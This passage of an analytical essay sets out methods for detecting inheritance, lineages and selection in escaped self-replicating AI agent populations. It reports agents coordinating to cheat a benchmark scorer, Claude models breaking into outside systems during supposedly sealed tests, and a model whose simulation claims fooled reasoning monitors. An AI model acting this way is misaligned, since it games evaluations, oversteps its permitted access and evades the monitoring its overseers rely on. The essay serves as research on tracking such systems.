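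A shared board also weakens the link between an instance's behavior and its own success. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. In a population of competing lineages, such agents would tend to leave fewer copies, unless the instances they helped were their relatives.

The nearest thing to inheritance on the board was a hand-over between two agents. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841, and PHASEONE10841 gave the newcomer a dossier of its own research into cheating. The newcomer, whose name METR prints as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of it, became the designated successor and began to coordinate hundreds of agents. METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that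 METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The dossier would have been an inherited file if PHASEONE10841 had started PHASEONE[big], but OpenAI had started the two agents separately, so the dossier passed horizontally. Its later influence on many other agents didn't create a line of descent.

### Comparing copies with their parents

An observer can't tell from similarity alone whether similar notes in many instances came from parents, a board or somewhere else. A simple test is to compare the average similarity between each copy's files and its parent's with the average similarity between the files of random pairs of instances that run the same model on the same task. The observer could measure similarity as, for instance, the number of five-word phrases that two sets of files share, divided by the number that occur in either.

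If parents and copies score 0.80 on average and random pairs score 0.55, the evidence of inheritance is the excess of 0.25. The score of 0.80 looks impressive by itself, but unrelated instances get most of the way there without inheriting anything from each other. One can also express the excess as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

$$r=\frac{S_{\text{parent}}-S_{\text{random}}}{1-S_{\text{random}}}=\frac{0.80-0.55}{1-0.55}\approx 0.56$$

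Geneticists measure relatedness in the same way, by how much more alike two individuals are than random members of their population. For the million identical copies described earlier, both scores are 1.00, so the excess is correctly zero.

If each copying preserves 56% of whatever made a lineage's files distinctive, an instance should also score about 0.69 with its grandparent and 0.63 with its great-grandparent, with scores for more distant ancestors approaching the 0.55 of random pairs. A message board would instead raise the score of random pairs, perhaps to 0.75, so related pairs would exceed them by much less.

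To test whether an excess could be due to luck, an observer can shuffle the parents, assigning each copy to some other instance's parent, and recalculate the average. If 10,000 shuffles almost never produce an average near 0.80, luck is a poor explanation. The observer must identify the real parents from something other than the files, such as records of which machine started which process, because identifying them by file similarity would make the test circular.

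A better method, for use in a closed laboratory, would adapt an experiment in which biologists swap eggs between birds' nests to see whether the chicks grow up to resemble their biological parents or the birds that raised them. Researchers could start a harmless agent on one instance's machine and task but give it another instance's notes. If the agent's own notes came to resemble the donor's, the files would be responsible, whereas a resemblance to the notes of the instance it replaced would point to the machine or the task. Nobody seems to have published either the similarity test or the swap for notes that AI agents pass to their copies.

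### Following one harmless edit

To measure how long a particular change survives, which average similarity doesn't show directly, researchers could insert a distinctive but useless sentence, such as a remark about a blue kettle, into one instance's notes and look for it in later generations. The sentence has to be useless because otherwise it might affect how many copies the instances carrying it leave. A change that helps its carriers multiply can look well preserved even when many copies lose it.

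Take 200 separate chains of harmless agents, each of which begins with the kettle sentence. If 118 chains still have it after five generations, 59% have kept it. With a loss rate of μ per copy, the expected share is

$$(1-\mu)^5=0.59$$

so μ is about 10%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 8% and 12%. At 10%, half of the chains would lose the sentence within about seven generations.

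To measure how often a sentence is lost in copying in an escaped population, researchers would compare each copy with its parent at the time of copying and calculate the share of copies that lack a sentence their parents had. Counting the instances that still have the sentence would mix these losses with those of lineages that vanished for other reasons, such as their computers being switched off.

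The loss rate determines how large an advantage must be for selection to build on it. If a variant's advantage comes from one line in its notes and a tenth of its copies lose that line, the variant must leave over 11% more copies than its rivals to maintain its share of the population. With a loss rate of 1%, it needs to leave just over 1% more.

Useful instructions probably last longer than a remark about a kettle, because a model that tidies up its notes will delete irrelevant sentences first. The experiment is therefore worth repeating with a useful instruction that is worded unusually. Instances would have a reason to keep the instruction, but its wording would still not affect how well they copied themselves.

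### Resemblance without inheritance

Many agents start from the same public material, such as template files from the developers of an agent framework and published skill files, which are instructions for a particular kind of task. If every instance downloads the same template, the comparison with random pairs corrects for this, because the template raises both scores equally. It's more of a problem when different parts of the population use different templates.

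For example, half of the instances might run on rented servers and download one template, while the other half run on household devices and download another. Two instances with the same template score 0.80, and two with different templates score 0.30, so random pairs average 0.55. If copies always end up on the same kind of machine as their parents, parents and copies score 0.80. These are the same numbers that looked like good evidence of inheritance, but here no instance has received any text from its parent. To detect the mistake, an observer would have to pick random pairs from the same kind of machine. Those pairs would also score 0.80, so parents and copies would no longer look unusually similar. The random pairs would also need to have similar start dates, since a copy usually starts soon after its parent and may download the same version of a template.

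Instances of the same model also tend to write the same text independently, as the agents in Anthropic's August study did when they named their branches of code. The random pairs must therefore run the same model. Copies usually run their parent's model, so they would resemble their parents more than they resembled a mixed population even if they had never seen their parents' notes.

The same habit can make copying look more faithful than it is. If copying loses a line half of the time, but 60% of the instances that lose it write it again independently, only 20% of copies will appear to lack it. Researchers could estimate how often this rewriting happens by asking isolated instances to write notes on the same task and checking which lines still appear. Those lines are useless as evidence of inheritance. An odd spelling mistake that never appears in isolation is much better evidence, even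 if it has no effect.

The similarity test can also miss real inheritance. A copy might summarise its parent's notes in completely different words but still record which setting saves memory. It therefore makes sense to compare behaviour as well as text, by giving parent and copy the same harmless problem and seeing whether they solve it the same way.

### Inheriting what a parent has learned

Digital Trends compares the Qwen experiment to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who thought that organisms passed on traits they had acquired during their lives. Animals mostly don't pass on what they learn through their genes, because learning doesn't rewrite the genes in sperm and eggs. An agent that writes down what it has learned and gives the file to its copy is passing on acquired traits, roughly as Lamarck described.

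The consequences can be large, at least in theory. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt when its environment changes. The paper is entirely mathematical and includes no experiments on agents. In its model, each individual chooses between two actions. In each generation, the same action succeeds for everyone, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring.

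As an illustration, instances might apply for servers at one of two companies, A and B. Only one accepts new customers in each generation, and it is A 80% of the time. A lineage that always applied to A would do well until the first time A refused, and then die out. In the long run the best lineage sends 80% of its instances to A and 20% to B. In general, if A accepts with probability p and a lineage sends a share f of its instances there, the average growth that it loses per generation, compared with the best lineage, is

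$$R=p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

A lineage that divides its instances equally has an R of about 0.19, so in a typical generation it falls about 18% behind the best lineage.

Under Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit fixed behaviour, and the population improves only as better lineages replace worse ones. If one instance in a million belongs to the 80/20 lineage and the rest divide equally, the better lineage needs about 72 generations on average to make up half the population. Lo and Zhao show that this can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare enough initially.

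Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learn, so a population doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread. If every instance's notes close half of the remaining gap in each generation, then after three generations the instances that began by dividing equally will send 76% of their number to A, and the growth they lose will have fallen to about 2% of what it was. All the lineages can improve at once, so the population may adapt very quickly without becoming more Darwinian. It becomes more Darwinian if different lineages learn different things, keep them to themselves, and leave more or fewer copies as a result.

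Lo and Zhao call their fastest mechanism agent-directed evolution. An individual makes several variants of itself, tests them, keeps the best, and decides how many to try. In their model, more variants always speed up adaptation. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly as 2 log n, where n is the number of variants, so trying 100 instead of 10 roughly doubles it. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. The ranking of the three mechanisms holds only if individuals learn well enough, and small AI models that make many mistakes may not.

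Faster adaptation doesn't always help the agents, because they may be testing for the wrong thing. In the model, an individual with a mistaken test converges on the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Similarly, hundreds of agents on the July message board spent days looking for ways to fool ExploitGym's scorer, because they believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not obtained its flag in the intended way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented this check, and that the scorer would have accepted the flags the agents could produce within hours. PHASEONE10841 passed the false belief on to PHASEONE[big] along with its dossier.

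Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can correct such errors, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on what happens, not on what individuals believe. The agents in July left no copies, so selection could not correct their errors. In an escaped population, lineages whose notes contained a harmful false belief would tend to leave fewer copies than lineages that had lost it.

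## Reconstructing who descends from whom

The third proposed sign is that an investigator can trace lineages. Most of the other measurements require a family tree, though a tree alone wouldn't show that a population was evolving.

Infrastructure records, such as cloud companies' logs of new machines and connections, suggest which instance started which. Shared edits in files recovered from different instances suggest that those instances have a common ancestor.

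### Records of machines, keys and transfers

When an instance copies itself to a rented server, different companies may each record part of the event. On a hijacked household device, the only record may be what the internet provider keeps.

| Record | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Machine start-up | An account requested a new machine at a certain time | A person or a scheduled script may have made the request, and no agent may ever have run there |
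| Account or key use | Somebody holding that password or key did something | Copies often inherit their parent's keys, so a whole lineage can look like one instance |
| Network connection | Two machines exchanged data at a certain time | Two existing instances may have been exchanging messages, or a relay may have hidden the true origin |
| File transfer | Certain files reached a certain machine | An instance may already have been running there, or a new copy may have fetched its files from a shared store that isn't its parent |

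No single record proves which instance is another's parent, but several records in the right order can come close. Shared keys are likely to be a common problem. If an instance P passes its cloud key to its copies Q and R, and a week later somebody uses the key to order a server for a new instance, any of the three could be the parent. If R's machine also connected to the new server a minute after the server started and sent it files, R is by far the most likely parent.

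Harnesses often keep their own logs. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design in which everything an agent does, including any change to its own rules, becomes an entry in a log that only grows. In its worked example, an agent researches an investment, and a reader can recover every step from the original goal to the final memo. Parentage would be easy to read from such a log. But somebody has to choose this design beforehand and keep the log where the agent can't alter it, and an escaped instance could move to a different harness. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of 90 studies, lists more complete and more verifiable records among the field's remaining needs.

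### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

Even a company with full access to its logs can overlook an important one. In July 2026 Anthropic looked for cases where Claude models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off. It scanned the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents where models had got into other organisations' systems.

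The scan relied on AI agents to search, and it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. An initial scan for signs such as public internet addresses flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

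No instance copied itself in any of these incidents, so they didn't test methods for tracing ancestry. Tracing ancestry would probably be harder than identifying break-ins, because a reader can recognise a break-in from one transcript but usually needs records from both parent and copy to link them. A missing transcript also does more damage to a family tree, because if it belongs to a parent, all of that parent's descendants look like a separate population with its own founder. Investigators of an escaped population would have to work from records scattered across many companies, and if they saw only some of the instances, they would see an even smaller share of the links.

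An instance's own account of where it came from may be unreliable. An agent may call itself the third copy of another agent only because its prompt describes it that way. Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. The monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and they accepted this. A cloud company's start-up log is safer evidence of descent because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

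### A small tree of edits

Suppose an investigator has the original version of an instruction file and recovers four altered versions, each from a different machine. The first has only edit a, the second has edits a and b, the third has a, b and c, and the fourth has a and d.

These files fit a single tree. Edit a came first, since every file has it. The line then split. On one branch an instance added b and a descendant later added c, while on the other an instance added d.

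Now a fifth file turns up with a, b and d. Geneticists have a quick check for this situation, the four-gamete test, which looks at two edits at a time:

| Edits in the file | Has b? | Has d? |
|---|---|---|
| a | no | no |
| a, b | yes | no |
| a, b, c | yes | no |
| a, d | no | yes |
| a, b, d (the fifth file) | yes | yes |

Some files now have neither b nor d, some have only b, some have only d, and some have both. No tree can produce all four combinations if each edit happened only once and nobody deleted it. Under those conditions, the files with b form a complete branch, and so do the files with d. Two branches can be separate, or one can be inside the other, but they can't partly overlap.

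The fifth file has three possible explanations. An instance with b may have picked up d from a message board or another lineage. Two instances may have made edit d independently. Or a lineage with a and b may have gained d, and one of its copies may then have deleted b. Geneticists usually worry less about such deletions, but agents often tidy up their notes.

The content of a shared edit helps show whether instances copied it or arrived at it independently. Several instances could easily have found the same memory-saving setting on their own, but a peculiar spelling mistake suggests copying, and the sentences around it may have been copied too.

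A tree can still be useful if a few pairs of edits conflict. Fifty edits make 1,225 pairs. If three pairs fail the test, inheritance from parent to copy still describes most of the history well, but if 400 fail, the instances have exchanged too much for a tree to describe their history. Nobody seems to have published results from applying this test to files that AI agents pass to one another.

Passing the test doesn't prove inheritance either. A framework's developers might release a template with edit a, then one with a and b, then one with a, b and c. Instances that downloaded the template at different times would have files that fit a perfect tree, but the tree would show how the template changed, not which instances descended from which.

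### Chain letters

Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, reconstructed the descent of texts quite similar to an agent's inherited files. The texts were 33 versions of a chain letter, collected between 1980 and 1995, that promised good luck to people who passed it on and threatened those who didn't. The versions averaged about 2,000 characters and included 15 different titles and 25 different names for the supposed original author.

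A standard genetic method, which lines up matching passages in order, was confused by two letters in which somebody had rearranged the sentences. Even without those two, it grouped three letters together apparently because they were short. The researchers therefore measured how much smaller two letters become when a program compresses them together instead of separately:

$$R=\frac{C(x)+C(y)-C(xy)}{C(xy)}$$

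Here C(x) is the compressed size of letter x, and C(xy) is the size of both letters compressed together. R is 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. If two agents' notes compress to 10 kilobytes each and 12 kilobytes together, R is 8/12, or about 0.67. Reordering paragraphs would hardly change R, which helps when agents keep reorganising their notes.

The resulting tree was almost perfect, in that letters that shared a distinctive feature nearly always sat together. One letter, L28, didn't fit. Most of its text placed it in a group whose members mention a sum of $470,000 or $470, but it had the older figure of $70,000 and the name "Gen. Welch", which otherwise appears only in older letters. Bennett and his co-authors concluded that somebody had written L28, or a closely related letter, with two different letters at hand. Edits b and d conflict in the same way.

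The researchers also had to use their judgement to place the tree's root, because the method doesn't determine which end is oldest. They put it near one of the oldest dated letters, but they had not recorded dates for most of the others. Nobody can calculate how much of the tree is right, because the true history is unknown.

In another use, the measure flagged two students' programming assignments as unusually alike. The students, who had immunity from punishment, said they had discussed how to tackle the problem but otherwise worked separately. Two instances of the same model could produce similar notes with even less contact.

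### Malware and the relatives of Mirai

Malware is a closer match in that it's software that spreads between computers, although people make most of the changes to it. *The Tangled Genealogy of IoT Malware* (Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues, 2020) studied 93,652 samples of malware for devices such as routers and cameras. Grouping the samples by general features and behaviour gave noisy results. Comparing their code function by function worked better, identifying over 200 variants in the largest families and showing that more than a hundred samples had the wrong names.

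The researchers first had to strip out standard library code, which was built into about 94% of the samples and would by itself have made them look related. An investigator comparing agents would also have to remove the harness's own code and any public templates.

*MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026) built a tree of 103,883 malware samples from 538 families. To check the tree, the paper compared its implied order of appearance for adjacent samples with the order in which people first submitted them to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The two orders agreed 87.1% of the time, against about 50% for random guessing. Agreement fell to 63.1% when the root was placed halfway along the tree's longest path instead of at the oldest sample. Submission dates are also only a substitute for the dates when the malware was written, which nobody knows.

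Mirai, a botnet that disrupted Twitter and Netflix in 2016, serves as a case study. Somebody leaked its source code, and many variants followed. One of them, MooBot, has 14 of 37 distinctive Mirai functions, including all the attack functions, along with new attacks built on them, as one would expect if somebody had extended Mirai's code. Bashlite shares only the functions for scanning and for killing other programs. According to the documented history, Mirai's creators had borrowed the scanning code from Bashlite.

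The tree nevertheless made Bashlite the closest of Mirai's descendants. The two are connected, but the tree reversed the direction and mistook borrowing for descent. The same mistake could happen with agents if one lineage adopted another's copying script. Algorithms of this kind also connect everything they are given, whether or not it is related. They linked Mirai to the Conti and Turla malware, a link for which Amalan and colleagues found no supporting evidence.

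*Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference* (Jang, Woo and Brumley, 2013) tested inferred lineages against known histories and reported a mean accuracy of over 84% for ordinary software and over 72% for 114 malware programs. That is accurate enough to suggest where to look, but I wouldn't expect every link in a family tree inferred this way to be right.

### Family trees of texts that agents wrote

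The closest trial on AI agents is *TerraLingua* (2026), a study by Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Each run started with twenty agents in a simulated world where they had to find food, could reproduce, and died after at most 100 time steps. They could also leave text files for others to read and modify. Afterwards, a Claude model read the complete logs, including what each agent had seen and remembered when it wrote a file, and inferred which earlier files had influenced the new one.

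The longest chain of files averaged 175 links in the main version of the experiment and 102 in a version with plentiful food. *TerraLingua* interprets the difference as a sign that agents with plentiful food built less on earlier work. But populations in the main version lasted about four times as long on average (1,671 steps against 419), so their chains had more time to grow. Comparisons of depth between lineages of escaped agents would also need to account for how long each lineage has existed.

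The study's family trees trace descent among files, and one file can have several parents. The simulator already had a record of which agent had produced which other agent. The study shows that a language model can propose a detailed history of texts when it has full logs, but an investigator with a handful of recovered files would have much less evidence.

### Combining dates, edits and contacts

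Epidemiologists can't determine who infected whom from the similarity between viruses alone. Didelot, Fraser and colleagues (2017) write in *Genomic Infectious Disease Epidemiology in Partially Sampled and Ongoing Outbreaks* that "a phylogenetic tree is not a transmission tree". Among agents, an instance P whose file contains edit a might start two copies, Q and R. Q keeps the file unchanged, and R adds edit b. If the investigator recovers only Q's and R's files, R looks like Q's offspring, though the two are siblings.

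Dates can narrow down the possibilities. *Bayesian Reconstruction of Disease Outbreaks by Combining Epidemiologic and Genomic Data* (Jombart, Cori and colleagues, 2014) combined virus genomes with the dates when doctors collected the samples. Its method, applied to the start of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, estimates likely infections and their dates, and allows for cases that nobody observed. *Methods Combining Genomic and Epidemiological Data in the Reconstruction of Transmission Trees* (Duault, Durand and Canini, 2022) counted 22 methods that combine the two kinds of data.

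A simplified version for agents could compare the start dates of possible parents. For example, suppose instance X started on day 10, and its parent is either P, which started on day 8, or Q, which started on day 3. If 30% of copies in sandbox trials of similar agents started two days after their parent and 3% started seven days after, the dates alone would favour P by ten to one.

But X's files differ from P's by four edits and from Q's by only one. If copying introduces one edit on average, and edits arise independently, the chance of exactly one is 0.368 and the chance of exactly four is 0.0153. Multiplying the two kinds of evidence gives

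$$P:\ 0.30\times0.0153\approx0.0046 \qquad Q:\ 0.03\times0.368\approx0.0110$$

If P and Q were equally likely to be X's parent beforehand, the probability that Q is the parent is now about 71%. A connection between P's machine and X's just before X started could make P the more likely parent again. If such a connection is 20 times as likely when P is the parent as when Q is, the probability for P rises to 89%.

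Campbell, Cori and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian inference of transmission chains*, added records of contact between patients in much the same way, because genomes are not very informative when a virus mutates too slowly. The calculation for X still assumes that its parent is P or Q. If the real parent is an instance nobody has found, 89% is misleadingly high. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on AI agents.

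### Copies that leave no trace

If every copy is exact, the files contain no information about the order in which the lines branched. Ten identical instances could be related through any of 34,459,425 branching trees, counting only trees in which each line splits in two, and their files fit all the trees equally well. For the million identical copies described earlier, infrastructure records would be the only evidence of which copy started which.

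Populations with occasional edits have a milder form of the problem. If one copy in ten introduces an edit, the other nine leave no mark in the files. The chain letters probably had gaps of this kind. Bennett and colleagues supposed that people photocopied a letter for several generations until it became hard to read, and then someone retyped it and introduced new mistakes. The tree could record the retypings but not the photocopies between them.

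*LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of language models by comparing their behaviour, and the tree broadly matched the order in which companies had developed them. Such a tree might show that one lineage of agents had switched to a retrained model, but it couldn't separate agents that run on identical weights.

### Markers that record descent

Researchers who run evolution experiments on computers can avoid this problem by adding data that changes with each copy. In 2022, Matthew Moreno, Emily Dolson and Charles Ofria introduced one such method, hereditary stratigraphy, for digital organisms, which are small programs or strings of data that copy themselves in a simulation. In each generation, the simulation adds a new random marker to the end of the list that an organism inherited. The markers do not affect the organism's behavior.

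Two organisms might have these lists:

- 7, 212, 45, 91, 3
- 7, 212, 45, 160, 88

The two lists agree on the first three markers and then differ, so the lines separated after the third. The lists are enough to show this without a central record of births. Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* that a mismatch definitely indicates a split, whereas a match can be a coincidence. One-byte markers have 256 possible values, so two separate lines match at a given position once in 256 times. With single-bit markers they match half the time, which makes a split look one generation more recent than it was, on average.

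The lists would grow forever unless some markers were discarded. The markers that are kept can be evenly spaced, or more of them can be recent, because living organisms' lines have mostly split recently. Discarding markers saves space but makes the dates of splits less precise. In the experiments in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024), each organism kept 68 markers at the coarsest setting and 1,239 at the finest.

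A simulation on one computer can record every parent and copy. This is harder when organisms move between many processors and some of the data goes missing, so the markers are most useful in those cases. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (2025) tested tree reconstruction on about a billion genomes. *Trust, but Verify* (2026) explains that the reconstruction is comparatively simple because researchers know when the simulation inserted each marker, whereas they usually don't know the order in which natural mutations occurred.

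The method should suit sandbox studies of AI agents, though nobody seems to have used it for them. The harness would add the markers to a file that the agent can't edit, so researchers would know the parents without relying on the notes. The comparison between parents and copies requires this. Researchers could also build one tree from the markers and another from the notes. A note that appeared on distant branches of the marker tree would probably have spread horizontally or arisen more than once.

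In an escaped population, markers can record ancestry only if somebody installs them before the escape and every later copy keeps adding to them. An instance that moved to a new harness would probably lose the marking system, and one that could edit its markers could give itself a false ancestry.

Even accurate markers don't show where a useful trait came from. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave small programs labels that recorded which group of successful programs had most recently passed material to their lineage. They warn that a program might carry a group's label but solve its task with code that mostly didn't come from that group. An agent could likewise descend from one lineage but have learned its most useful behavior from another.

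### What the shape of a tree suggests

Once investigators have a tree, they may find that a few branches hold most of the living instances. Selection would produce this pattern if those branches had inherited an advantage, but luck can also produce it more easily than one might think.

If two identical founders start a population in which every instance is equally likely to make the next copy, then when the population reaches 100, the number descended from the first founder is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. About 20% of the time, one of the founders will have at least 90 of the 100 descendants. Early luck matters most because a founder that makes the first few copies has more descendants to make the next ones.

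*Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure* found that selection is one of several things that strongly affect a tree's shape. Another is whether the population is divided between separate places or ways of life, since old branches can survive side by side when they don't compete directly. Agents on rented servers and agents on household devices might persist as two deep branches for that reason. The timing of the splits can help estimate how fast each branch grew, but that too requires comparing branches in similar conditions.

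The tree may also be lopsided only because investigators recovered more evidence from some places than from others. Suppose two branches are equally large, one running on a cloud company's servers and the other on household devices. If the company hands over files from 80% of its instances, and investigators recover files from only 10% of the devices, 89% of the files will come from the cloud branch. Adding more files from the same company would make the tree more detailed without correcting the imbalance. To correct it, investigators would need to estimate how many instances they are missing in each place and weight the branches accordingly.

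## Measuring heritable differences in spread

The fourth proposed sign is a heritable difference in spread, meaning that instances of some variants leave more working copies than others, and so do their descendants. This comes closer than the other three signs to showing selection, which occurs when an inherited trait causes such a difference. A family tree can show that one branch outgrew another, but not whether its members inherited anything that helped them.

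The size of the population doesn't show whether selection is happening. Suppose 900 escaped instances belong to variant A and 100 to variant B. In one generation, each A instance leaves 1.5 working copies on average and each B instance leaves 1.8, so the next generation has 1,530 instances and B's share rises from 10% to 11.8%. If defenders shut down half of the new copies at random, about 765 instances remain, but B's share still rises to about 11.8%. If computing instead became cheap enough for every instance to leave three copies, the population would triple while B's share stayed at 10%.

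### The Price equation

The standard way to separate selection from other changes is an equation that George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait that can be expressed as a number, z, changes in a population. For example, z could be the length of an instance's notes. It could also be 1 for an instance with B's distinctive trait and 0 for an instance without it, so that the average of z is B's share of the population.

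Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation in a few lines. Let q_i be the share of the population that belongs to type i, w_i the average number of working copies that its members leave, and w̄ the average of w over the whole population. The share of the next generation that descends from type i is

$$q_i'=q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

Some of those descendants may have lost their parents' trait. Let z_i′ be the average trait among them, and Δz_i = z_i′ − z_i the average change from parent to copy. The change in the population's average trait is then

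$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_i q_i'z_i'-\sum_i q_iz_i=\sum_i (q_i'-q_i)\,z_i+\sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i$$

Substituting for q_i′ gives the usual form:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance, Cov(w,z), is positive if instances with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. E(wΔz) is the average change in the trait from parent to copy, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls these two parts selection and transmission.

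In the example, w̄ is 1.53. The covariance is the average of w times z, 0.18, minus the product of their averages, 0.153, which is 0.027. Dividing by 1.53 gives a rise in B's share of about 0.018, from 10% to 11.8%. If 5% of B's copies lose the trait, the transmission part is 0.1 × 1.8 × (−0.05)/1.53, or about −0.006, and B's share rises only to 11.2%.

Larger losses can stop B from gaining on A. If one copy in six loses the trait, each B leaves 1.8 × 5/6 = 1.5 copies that still have it, the same number that each A leaves, so B stops gaining however rare it is. When B makes up 10% of the population, 15% losses are enough to stop its share from growing, because the copies that lose the trait become As. With these figures, B's share settles at 1 − 6μ, where μ is the loss rate, so at 5% losses it would settle at 70% and A would never disappear. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission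 and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes in general terms such a balance between selection, which improves a trait, and transmission, which degrades it.

The covariance also equals the variance of z times the slope of the best-fit straight line for w against z. Here the variance is 0.09 and the slope is 0.3, which again gives 0.027. For the million identical copies described earlier, the variance is zero, so the selection part is zero even if the population doubles every day.

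The derivation of the Price equation doesn't require genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies the equation to language and notes that it also covers learning and culture. The equation should work for inherited files, though nobody appears to have calculated it for a population of AI agents.

The equation gives an exact account of what has already changed, which someone monitoring escaped agents would want first. Some theorists nevertheless consider it empty. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer's remark that you win by scoring one more goal than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. The critics are right that the equation can't predict anything without further assumptions. It also doesn't explain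 why B left more copies, since a lucky week would produce a positive covariance just as a better copying script would.

### How fast a variant gains

If both variants keep the same average numbers of copies, and no copies lose the trait, there is a simpler way to follow B over many generations. Let p be B's share. The odds of B, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of 1.8/1.5 = 1.2 per generation, so their logarithm rises by a constant amount:

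$$\ln\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}+\ln\frac{1.8}{1.5}$$

The last term is about 0.18. For B to grow from 10% to 50%, its odds must rise from 1/9 to 1. That is an increase of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in log odds, which takes about 12 generations.

Even when B's advantage over A is constant, its share of the population grows unevenly. B gains 1.8 percentage points in a generation when it has 10% of the population, 4.5 points when it has 50%, and 1.5 points when it has 90%. An observer who plotted the share might think that B's advantage had grown and then faded. On the log-odds scale, a constant advantage produces a straight line, so a bend would mean that the advantage had changed, perhaps because a new defence hit B harder than A.

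Copying losses also bend the line. With 5% losses, B would take about 21 generations instead of 12 to reach 50%, and the line would flatten as B approached 70%.

If the variants have different generation times, the observer should plot the log-odds against days. The slope is then the difference between the variants' daily growth rates. In the earlier example, where one type splits after one day and the other after two, the slope is about 0.35 per day.

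### Whether copies inherit their parents' success

Parent–offspring regression can show whether success in spreading is heritable even when the observer doesn't know which trait is responsible. This is useful because instances might differ in thousands of lines of text, and nobody would know which lines mattered. For each instance, the observer counts the working copies it left and the working copies that one of those copies left in turn. The observer then fits a straight line that predicts the second count from the first. A slope near 0 means a successful parent's copies do no better than any others, and a slope of 1 means they keep its whole advantage.

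This test is very weak when applied to single instances. If the number of copies each instance makes varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution, the expected slope in the A and B example is well under 0.01, even with perfect inheritance. Many As leave three copies and many Bs leave none, because chance accounts for nearly all of the variation between individual instances. Distinguishing such a slope from zero would take more than 100,000 parent-copy pairs, even though B would become the majority in about 12 generations.

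Averaging within each lineage makes the test much stronger. Suppose the observer sorts the population into many lineages, a tenth of them containing only Bs and the rest only As. For each lineage, the observer averages the number of copies over 1,000 instances in one generation and another 1,000 in the next, then fits the line to these averages. Most of the chance variation cancels out, and the expected slope rises to about 0.84.

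A high slope shows only that successful agents tend to have successful copies. A lineage might do well because every copy starts in the same poorly defended data centre as its parent, and an observer would still have to rule out this and other explanations. Nobody appears to have run this regression on AI agents either.

### How epidemiologists measure a variant's advantage

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists had to estimate the advantages of new virus variants while the number of infections rose and fell for many other reasons. The simplest approach was to compare two variants in several places. *Estimating the transmission advantage of the D614G mutant strain of SARS-CoV-2* covers ten countries where viruses with the D614G mutation circulated alongside viruses without it in the first half of 2020. The ratio of mutant to original viruses rose in all ten, which would be hard to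 explain by local accidents.

*Analysis of 6.4 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes identifies mutations associated with fitness* (Obermeyer, Jankowiak and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to thousands of lineages at once. Its model, PyR₀, uses each lineage's share of the genomes from a region in each two-week period rather than the total number of genomes. A lockdown or testing drive that affects all lineages equally therefore has little influence on the result.

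PyR₀ treats a lineage's growth rate as the sum of small effects from its mutations. The mutation H655Y appeared independently in 33 lineages, so the model could use all 33 to estimate its effect. It estimated that H655Y raised fitness by about 5% per generation, assumed to be 5.5 days. BA.2, an Omicron lineage, had many helpful mutations, and its estimated fitness was 8.9 times that of the original virus. An advantage that big would take variant B from 10% to about half of the population in one generation.

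The model needed 6,466,300 dated genomes from 1,560 regions, but once it had been trained on other lineages, it could estimate a new lineage's fitness from very few. When Obermeyer and colleagues reran it on the data available at earlier dates, it identified BA.2's high fitness by mid-December 2021 from 76 genomes. Its forecasts for the main variants were reliable for one to two months, unless a completely new strain appeared.

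For agents, an edit to an inherited file would correspond to a mutation, and a cloud company or a type of device might correspond to a region. An edit that appeared in many lineages and went with faster growth in most of them would be a good candidate for a heritable advantage. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that observational data can't show that a mutation causes faster growth, and they tested some mutations in the laboratory. Their model also assumes that mutations act independently. That could be a poor assumption for agents, since an instruction to run a script is useless without the script.

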